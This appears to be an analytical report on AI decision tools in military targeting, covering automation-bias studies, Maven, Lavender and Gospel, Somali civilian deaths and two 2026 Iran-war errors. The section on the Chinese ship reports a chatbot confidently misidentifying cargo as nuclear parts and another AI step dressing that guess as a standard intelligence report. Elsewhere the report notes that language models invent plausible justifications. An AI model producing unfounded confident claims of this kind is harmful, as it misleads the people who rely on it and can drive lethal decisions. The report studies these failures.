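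The evidence for a difference in following wrong advice is stronger, although it depends on only 20 errors by cadets. The cadets' military training or their courses on AI may explain the difference. They were also better at the task, and people who can see that an aircraft is friendly need advice less. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The same regression found no effect of AI background on these errors, which is some evidence against the courses being the explanation.

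The civilians were also surveyed earlier, in 2022. By the time the cadets answered in 2025, chatbots were common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of people's first answer, but their willingness to change it on an AI's advice could well have shifted. The civilians also came from nine countries, whereas the cadets were at an American academy.

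The best sign that the cadets were discriminating is that they switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, whether it was an AI or a person. The young civilians made almost no distinction. Both kinds of adviser were in fact right equally often, but the cadets had no way to know that. Relying on such descriptions would be a bad habit in a headquarters where someone had exaggerated how well a tool had been tested.

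Nobody in the survey had been awake for twenty hours or was under pressure from a superior officer to approve a target. The test took about 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. It also did not measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

People probably also followed wrong advice less often because they had to identify the aircraft before seeing the advice, so following it meant openly changing their answer. Skitka's students could obey the prompt without ever looking at the gauge, and they followed wrong advice far more often. Many military displays are more like Skitka's. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, saw a missile symbol before they had formed any view. For an officer in that position, 8 per cent is probably too low an estimate of how often wrong advice would be followed.

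### Why a more accurate tool can be harder to check

Militaries would soon stop using a real targeting tool that was right only half the time, but greater accuracy can also cause problems. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues call this paradoxical, because improving the machine can make people use it worse.

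The usual explanation is that people don't pay enough attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that attention is central to both automation bias and the related failure to monitor a machine closely. A person who checks a hundred outputs and finds nothing wrong learns that checking is usually wasted effort, and always has other work to do. People have more reason to keep checking a machine that visibly fails from time to time.

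Some of this is perfectly sensible. People ought to check a reliable tool less often than an unreliable one, and it becomes automation bias only when they cut back further than the tool's accuracy justifies. What matters in the end is how many errors get past both the machine and the person:

errors that get through = machine's error rate × share of its errors that people miss.

Suppose an old tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors. Then 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent of its outputs are errors that get through. A better tool is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, but its users have relaxed and catch just 20 per cent of the errors, so 0.03 × 0.80 = 2.4 per cent get through, which is slightly worse. If the tool improves until it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, only 0.9 per cent get through even if users catch just 10 per cent of the errors.

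| Tool (invented figures) | Wrong outputs | Errors that users catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Better | 3% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Best | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |

Although the paradox is no argument against accurate tools, it means that a military cannot work out a new tool's safety from its error rate by assuming that officers will catch the same share of mistakes as before. When errors are rare, officers almost stop expecting them.

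How often people follow a machine's wrong advice depends on what they have seen the machine do. Officers who watched for nuclear attack during the Cold War dealt with harmless readings every day, so they had constant practice at doubting alarms. Someone who approves target lists may never learn which entries were wrong, and so could come to think the tool is more accurate than it is.

### Do professionals do better?

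Experiments with laboratory volunteers may overstate how often people follow wrong advice from a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to hurry. One task was to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real work, and these included all four that found no bias.

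*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice improved the overall performance of pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue for disease. Automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of cases. More commonly, the pathologists stuck to their first opinion whether or not the AI was right. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. It may have made the resulting errors more serious.

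Expertise evidently helps, but the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts too. A pathologist who has already examined a slide has an opinion to defend, while a pilot who sees a fire warning may believe there is no time to form one. A missile crew is usually in a situation more like the pilot's.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, and when they already had a favourable view of AI. The review adds that the size of this bias varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether people must answer for the result. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, officers will probably approve more wrong targets than these laboratory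 rates suggest.

Most evidence about senior officers is about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying several features of the AI systems it described at once to find which ones raised or lowered trust. For strategic decisions, the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members had doubts about working with AI in an imagined war against a comparably strong enemy.

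Nobody tested whether these officers would notice a wrong recommendation. They sound unlikely to believe whatever a computer told them, but they were answering questions about systems they had time to think over. The pilots in the engine-fire experiment had already shut down the engine when they gave equally careful answers on their questionnaire.

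## How do the AI tools now in military use reach a recommendation, and what can a commander check?

A commander using the AI tools now in military use can usually check where a proposed target is, what it looks like and which weapons could reach it. It is much harder to find out how old the underlying records are, whether two reports come from the same source, or how often the software makes mistakes in that kind of terrain. Most of the many steps that lead to a recommendation are finished before anything appears on the commander's screen.

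*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the limits of these tools under three headings, and a single recommendation can suffer from all three. Scope covers what the tool is for and the conditions in which it works. Data covers whether the information behind the tool supports its conclusions. Human-machine interaction covers how well the user and the tool work together.

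### From a satellite image to a fire order

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the US military's best-known targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video. According to Lawfare, early users saw Maven's detections on whatever screen they already used to watch the footage. Palantir then built a single platform for the video, the detections and other data. A viewer can check a box drawn on live video by looking at what is inside it, but a symbol on a map doesn't show the evidence behind it.

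Suppose a headquarters is using Maven to search a valley for mobile missile launchers. Maven draws on drones, radar, satellites and text reports (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Places that drones visit frequently produce more detections than places they rarely visit, and an enemy can put out decoys. Records can also be out of date, and unless the display shows dates, one from last year can look the same as one from this morning. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) found that much of the data for planning air strikes and resupply sits in spreadsheets and slides, which different commands struggle to keep consistent.

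Image models then look for targets. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes algorithms that search optical and radar satellite images for launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The whole staff can see the results in Maven in real time. Such models often fail in conditions unlike their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston but might not work in Germany or Russia.

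Say the model gives a score of 0.9 to a long vehicle parked beside a barn. That score is a probability only if about 90 per cent of the objects that score 0.9 really are launchers, which developers have to establish by testing. Even then, it holds only where the base rate is the same as in the tests. If half the vehicles in the test images were launchers, a score of 0.9 turned even odds into odds of 9 to 1, so the image multiplied the odds by nine. In a valley with one launcher for every 99 lorries, the same image gives odds of

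9 × 1/99 = 1/11,

which is one chance in twelve. The screen would still show 0.9.

A correct detection can also mislead. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle doesn't establish whether the people inside are fighters.

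The next step, fusion, combines the detection with other information about the same place. Suppose there is also a report of a radio call that is 20 times as likely near a launcher as near a lorry. The odds that the object is a launcher rise to 20/11, a probability of about 65 per cent. But if the report is really a garbled reference to an analyst's note on the same satellite image, it adds no evidence, and the chance is still one in twelve. The same arithmetic applies whether software or an officer combines the evidence. The user sees two reports that agree whether or not the second is independent, much as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

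The launcher is now a candidate target, and the software can rank it against others and suggest what to fire at it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer can check these figures fairly easily if the records of friendly units are current. Missing information is harder to notice. A clinic that opened beside the barn last month won't lower the target's rank if it isn't in the database.

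Finally, after a person approves, Maven automatically sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a common source of mistakes but also a person who might have noticed that something was wrong.

### Asking a language model

Maven's baseline functions also include generative AI, and by 2025 deployed American forces were using chatbot-style tools to analyze intelligence (CSET, *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, 2025).

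When an analyst asks, for example, which bridges over a river can carry tanks, the software typically searches a store of documents and gives a language model the question along with the passages that seem relevant. The model then writes an answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each according to what is likely to come next.

The search may miss the engineers' latest survey, and nothing in the answer will show that it is missing. It may instead find a survey from before a flood. The model may also fill a gap with a plausible but false sentence, as fluent as the true ones around it. If the tool provides links, the analyst can check whether a document supports a sentence, but not which documents the search failed to find. Asking the model to justify its answer is a poor substitute, because it writes the justification the same way it wrote the answer. CSET warns that language models can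 invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

Sources and doubts can also disappear as people summarise summaries. For example, an engineer might write that a bridge "may" hold a tank if the eastern pier is sound. The brigade summarises this as "should hold", and the corps commander's briefing lists the bridge as a crossing. The commander would need to open the original report to find the condition about the pier.

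Suppose the commander asks for three courses of action for crossing the river. The model drafts plans with forces, timings and risks. Staff can check distances, fuel and the weight of the tanks, but they can't check a statement that the enemy will probably withdraw. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions of what people will do. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of battle have been adequately validated unless they were based on physics. If a draft gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of success, there may be no record of past predictions to support that number. Even with perfect software, some uncertainty would remain because the enemy may not have decided what to do.

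Probasco and colleagues were also uneasy about early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, drafted plans and sent commands to drones. Developers can test a tool thoroughly for a few defined tasks, but users can type any question into a chat window, and it looks the same whether or not anyone has tested the tool for that use.

### Three kinds of opacity

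An officer who asks why a particular vehicle is on the target list may be unable to find out because of how the model works, where its data came from, or what is kept secret.

An image model contains millions of adjustable numbers, and even its developers can't give a reliable step-by-step account of why it produced a score of 0.9. The officer would benefit from a record of how often the model has been right about similar images in similar terrain, but having more time would not help much.

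A recommended target may come from a database entry, and nobody at headquarters may know who made the entry, when, or from what evidence. Software can preserve this information by keeping a source and date attached to every entry, including when someone copies the entry into a summary.

*Secrecy between units.* Classification rules can keep the information needed to check a recommendation from the person who needs it, even if another officer may be able to read it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe tools that filter or edit information according to what each recipient may see. An ally might then receive coordinates without the warning that the source is doubtful. The ally needs someone with access to check the evidence and vouch for it, because a better model would not solve this problem.

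The kind of problem matters because money spent on fixing one may do nothing for the others. For example, a formula simple enough for anyone to follow will still send a missile to the wrong place if the address is ten years out of date.

Opacity also makes it hard to learn from mistakes, because a command can't work out how often AI misled it unless it knows which strikes relied on AI. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that Central Command's chief technology officer credited Maven's algorithms with helping to identify them. Airwars and The Independent later found that the strikes had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command said it "did not know" about AI's part in the strikes.

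### What is in use in late 2026

Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025. It had 50,000 by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with secure funding, by the end of September.

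The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences in October, and in November the Coast Guard was seeking Maven too (*Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). Having fewer systems should mean fewer conflicting versions of the same target list, but it also leaves fewer independent sources that could reveal an error in Maven.

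Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to overcome barriers to data sharing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle to new tools is these barriers rather than writing the software.

Kahn and colleagues list Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine data from battlefield sensors and make recommendations. Less is public about China. Its military has asked developers for software to help battalion and company commanders make decisions, and a Chinese company, StarSee, has offered a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". Neither fact shows how widely Chinese units use such tools.

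### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, Israel has used Gospel mainly to propose buildings as targets, and Lavender to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a check of several hundred names had found about 90 per cent to be correct. They also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

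Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the first reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point only in a footnote and do not say how long reviews took. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders without privileged access can hardly establish what such a system contributed to a particular strike.

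If the 90 per cent figure is right, it is more useful than most claims of accuracy, because the officers reportedly sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, so the figure takes the base rate into account. Among 37,000 marked people, it would mean about 3,700 wrong names. But it applies only to the threshold used at the time of the sample. Commanders who accept a lower score will get more names, and probably a larger share of wrong ones.

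No comparable error rate for Gospel is public. The Israeli military said in 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between Gospel's recommendation and a person's own identification of the target. A match would be good evidence if the person worked from the raw intelligence without seeing the recommendation. If the person saw the recommendation first, a match might only show that people seldom disagreed with Gospel.

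### What the tools offer

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to grave mistakes that large staffs made with older methods, such as bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. An earlier CSET study, quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, described the process without Maven as manual, inefficient and prone to error at every stage from collecting data to granting permission.

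The best-known figure in Maven's favour is that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. The corps developed the system through a series of exercises, so the figure probably compares an exercise with a war. It also doesn't show how many targets were wrong. Still, even a much smaller saving would free many people for other work, including checking.

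Speed can make strikes more accurate too. The standard American cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours, and a launcher can move a long way in that time. A faster cycle would let planners use more recent information. A shared database would also spare them from reconciling spreadsheets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that mismatched versions of those spreadsheets can lead to civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

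Whether targets get better checks depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. CSET's study described the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to decide whether to move a supply lorry, but it is very little for deciding whether the people in a vehicle are fighters.

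### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to measure what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven arrived. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven's algorithms reached an American base there in December 2017. Namir Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

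| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, because at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. With so few strikes, a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

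The counts also depend on which reports one accepts. An older summary, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The new analysis gives 104 for just four years, presumably because it includes more doubtful cases.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". Officers lower in the command chain also gained the power to approve strikes. Part of the effect of these looser rules falls in the "before" period, but they could easily explain much of the increase after Maven.

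Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Despite its title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, although a comparison this rough might have missed a modest benefit as easily as a modest harm.

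Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from there. They are also weak evidence about the accuracy of the models in use nine years later.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, which does not address the Somali figures. A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could provide those data, if it kept them.

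## What part did AI tools play in the errors of the 2026 Iran war?

AI tools seem to have played different parts in the two best-known errors of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a missile hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Nobody had corrected the target record, which was years out of date, and AI may have contributed only by speeding up the campaign. The second error apparently began with the AI. Later that spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons.

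Much of the evidence in both cases comes from unnamed people. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the school strike. CNN based its story about the ship on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Reports of the number killed range from about 120 to more than 170, partly because the lowest figure counts only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children, while Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives more than 150 deaths in all. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).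 Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives more than 170 in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026).

American responsibility is close to certain, although by late September the US military had not officially accepted it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said the military knew within hours. Iran's government has an obvious interest in that claim, but Cooper's testimony also points to American responsibility.

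The best account of what went wrong is a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that American forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It is unclear whether the analyst wrote that the building had become a school or only that it looked different.

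The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, the year of the note. Depending on the month, they may have been taken just before the site changed, or they may have shown the changes on close inspection.

The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in corrections. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. GAO pointed out long-standing weaknesses in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. So the Minab record was probably not an isolated case, and planners had good reason to distrust old entries that nobody had recently checked.

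Bloomberg also reported that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. This supports the Los Angeles Times on the main point, though both outlets may have relied on some of the same officials. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked.

At least two later checks could have caught the mistake. Albergotti writes that reviewers normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can request a software comparison of new and old satellite images. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether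 anyone vetted this one or compared the images.

### Did people or AI cause the strike?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed humans. They argued that planners would have chosen the compound, a fixed site, long before the war. It had probably been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. They said AI mostly helps find moving or unknown targets, so it had little to do with this one. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Reuters even found the school in Iranian business listings.

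This is plausible, but much of it describes how Americans usually choose targets rather than how they chose this one. The sources told Albergotti that the compound "would have been" a planned target and was "likely" on the old list. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst did notice the change, which makes it harder to blame the analysts as a group. The managers who had left two databases unconnected for years were partly responsible for the failure.

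Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error. Software that searched the web or compared old and new images might well have found the school. But American forces were already using Maven, and either no one ran such a check or it failed. A language model that read only the official database would have repeated the mistake, and would probably have stated it confidently.

American forces are known to have used Maven in the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said so publicly in May, according to a Breaking Defense report cited by Fudan University. What Maven did with this target is much less clear. Pentagon officials say the software does not select or remove targets by itself. It may have put the school near the top of a list, displayed an entry that people had already chosen, or only sent the strike order to the unit that fired.

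Even the figure of about 1,000 targets on the first day is uncertain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000. If both are right, commanders struck almost as many targets as the model proposed, which would be alarming. It seems more likely that a single figure changed meaning as journalists repeated it. Albergotti describes a more modest role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents for Maven's users.

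The opposing view is that AI made the campaign so fast that people no longer had time to check the targets. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that the bodies meant to oversee human review were underfunded. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI chose the school. If a staff working by hand could have prepared only 200 strikes for the first day, the compound might not have been among them, or someone might have examined it longer.

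Suppose reviewers had two days to recheck 1,000 planned targets, and a careful check of each one, including a web search and a new satellite image, took half an hour. The work would take 500 hours, which twenty-one analysts working twelve hours a day could finish in time. Two analysts working the same hours would have less than three minutes for each target.

These assumptions are invented, but they suggest that speed alone does not explain the first day. Albergotti writes of thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists, so the United States could have found twenty-one of them. It also had seven years to correct this record. The argument about speed is stronger for later days, when new targets appeared that nobody could have reviewed before the war.

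A shortage of qualified people may matter more than a shortage of time. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. In Albergotti's article, he warned that people could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. Shanahan helped bring AI into American targeting, so he is not a habitual opponent of the technology.

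Speed and human error are also compatible explanations, because if a tool lets staff strike more targets from an old database, more of the database's errors will lead to deaths. To find out whether that happened at Minab, investigators would need to know who opened the target's record before the strike, how long they spent on it and which images they saw.

### What the military investigated and changed

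The Pentagon may already have that information. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, CNN reported that a standard review of the intelligence was still delayed. Lawmakers had demanded the investigation's findings three days before that report (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

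According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold its Minab school report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. That is hard to reconcile with the delay in July, unless the investigators finished their work while the separate intelligence review was still pending.

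Without waiting for publication, Central Command has made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report of 22 September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and stricter procedures require them to refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

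The new checks would probably have flagged the school, because even business listings mentioned it. The public sources are the most valuable part of the checks because they do not depend on the official database. But many civilian buildings have no listing, so the software cannot detect an error in the record of, for example, a private house where several families have taken shelter.

Analysts might also assume that somebody has checked any target without a flag. This would be an error of omission, like those of the flight-simulator students who missed events when their computer aid gave no prompt. More AI could therefore catch many stale records but make people less likely to find the rest.

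Maven also cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a former barracks as a clinic, an analyst might remove the building from that night's list, but unless someone also changes the database, the clinic will still appear as a barracks to the next planner, or to an ally who uses different software. The analyst's warning would stay in one system, much like the 2019 note. Some targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times wanted to connect the databases as well as add AI, and connecting them seems more important for this particular fault.

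### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. The story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on unnamed sources. Four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two, including one of the first pair, said that military aircraft were in the air, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Only one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

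The error began when an analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command and says that the information came from its Pacific branch in Hawaii. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the Pacific branch itself.

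CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of intercepted communications held by the government suggests it was a government system, unless the analyst pasted secret material into a public chatbot. The difference may not have affected the answer much. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

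It is also unclear how the chatbot went wrong. It might have misread an ambiguous item on the manifest, such as metal tubing that both a refinery and an enrichment plant could use. It might have combined two reports about different ships, or added a detail that was in neither. An intercepted message might also have been misleading, in which case a person could have made the same mistake. CNN's sources said the chatbot misidentified the cargo, which makes the last possibility less likely, but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

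### Why did people believe the report?

The analyst's second use of AI probably made the claim much more convincing, though it added no evidence about the cargo. According to Ynet, officials were used to treating reports in this format as reliable. An officer who reads one normally assumes that an analyst has studied the sources, looked for other explanations and chosen words such as "probably" with care. If the same officer had seen the chatbot's answer on the analyst's screen, the obvious question would have been where the claim came from.

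A polished document used to be some evidence of careful work, because a trained person had to spend time writing it. A language model can produce one just as polished from a guess. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also notes that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems, and that no single standard exists for verifying their output. So a reader could not have known which checks, if any, the analyst had made.

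Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's conclusion without checking it well enough. It is less true of the officials who received the report. They apparently didn't learn that AI had helped produce it until they re-examined it, so at first they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. Training officers to doubt machines would not have helped them, because they did not know they were reading a machine's conclusion. Something like the reverse happened on the Vincennes, where a sailor's "F-14" label looked like part of the Aegis picture.

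Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a programme on wargames and crises at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found the story easy to believe. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers", she told Keating. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, said that bad officers don't question where their data come from or tell others how uncertain they are. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

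She is right that this problem predates chatbots. But a careless officer who wrote reports by hand could produce only a limited number, and had to read something about the cargo first. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Nobody has compared how often reports were wrong before and after analysts began to use chatbots, so it is unknown whether such errors have become more common or only quicker to make.

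### How did officials find the error?

Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found both the AI's involvement and the mistake about the cargo. CNN's account does not explain why they looked. They may have been following a routine that requires someone to trace the sources before any boarding. A nuclear specialist may have found the cargo description odd, or another agency may have had better information about the ship.

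How reassuring the outcome is depends largely on how the false report was caught. A routine check would probably catch the next one too, although it ought to happen before aircraft take off. If the report was caught only because a sceptical officer happened to be on duty, the next one might get through. In either case, somebody must have been able to reach the evidence behind the document, as the duty officers did in 1979 and 1980 when they compared NORAD's display with data from the satellites and radars.

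The officials also had more time than most people who receive a false warning. A ship moves slowly, and aircraft can follow it while someone makes another call. If the same chatbot had reported that a missile launcher was about to fire, the officials might not have had time to check the report.

Someone stopped the ship error before the operation began, but nobody stopped the one at Minab. The table shows where each falls in the sequence from a wrong output to a war.

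| Link | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data or inference | Database listed a military site (several news reports) | Chatbot misidentified the cargo (unnamed sources) |
| Recommendation | School became a target; Maven's part unknown | AI-written report in the standard format (unnamed sources) |
| Human acceptance | Reviewers did not remove it; what they examined is unknown | Officials believed the report at first (unnamed sources) |
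| Order | American forces struck (all but admitted) | Forces prepared to board, then officials halted the operation (unnamed sources) |
| Adversary's response | The two countries were already at war; any separate effect is unknown | None known, because nobody boarded the ship |

The number of decisions may help explain the different outcomes. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single, unusual operation with obvious risks, so senior people had good reason to examine the intelligence. The school was one of about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, and its record looked like all the others.

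### What officials and Congress have said

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions about the ship. An unnamed defence official later told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". This is a standard reply and is not evidence for or against the story.

Analysts quoted in a Chinese state newspaper saw the report as a reason for the US and China to cooperate. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University called for joint arrangements to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. Shen thought the two countries could do this without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

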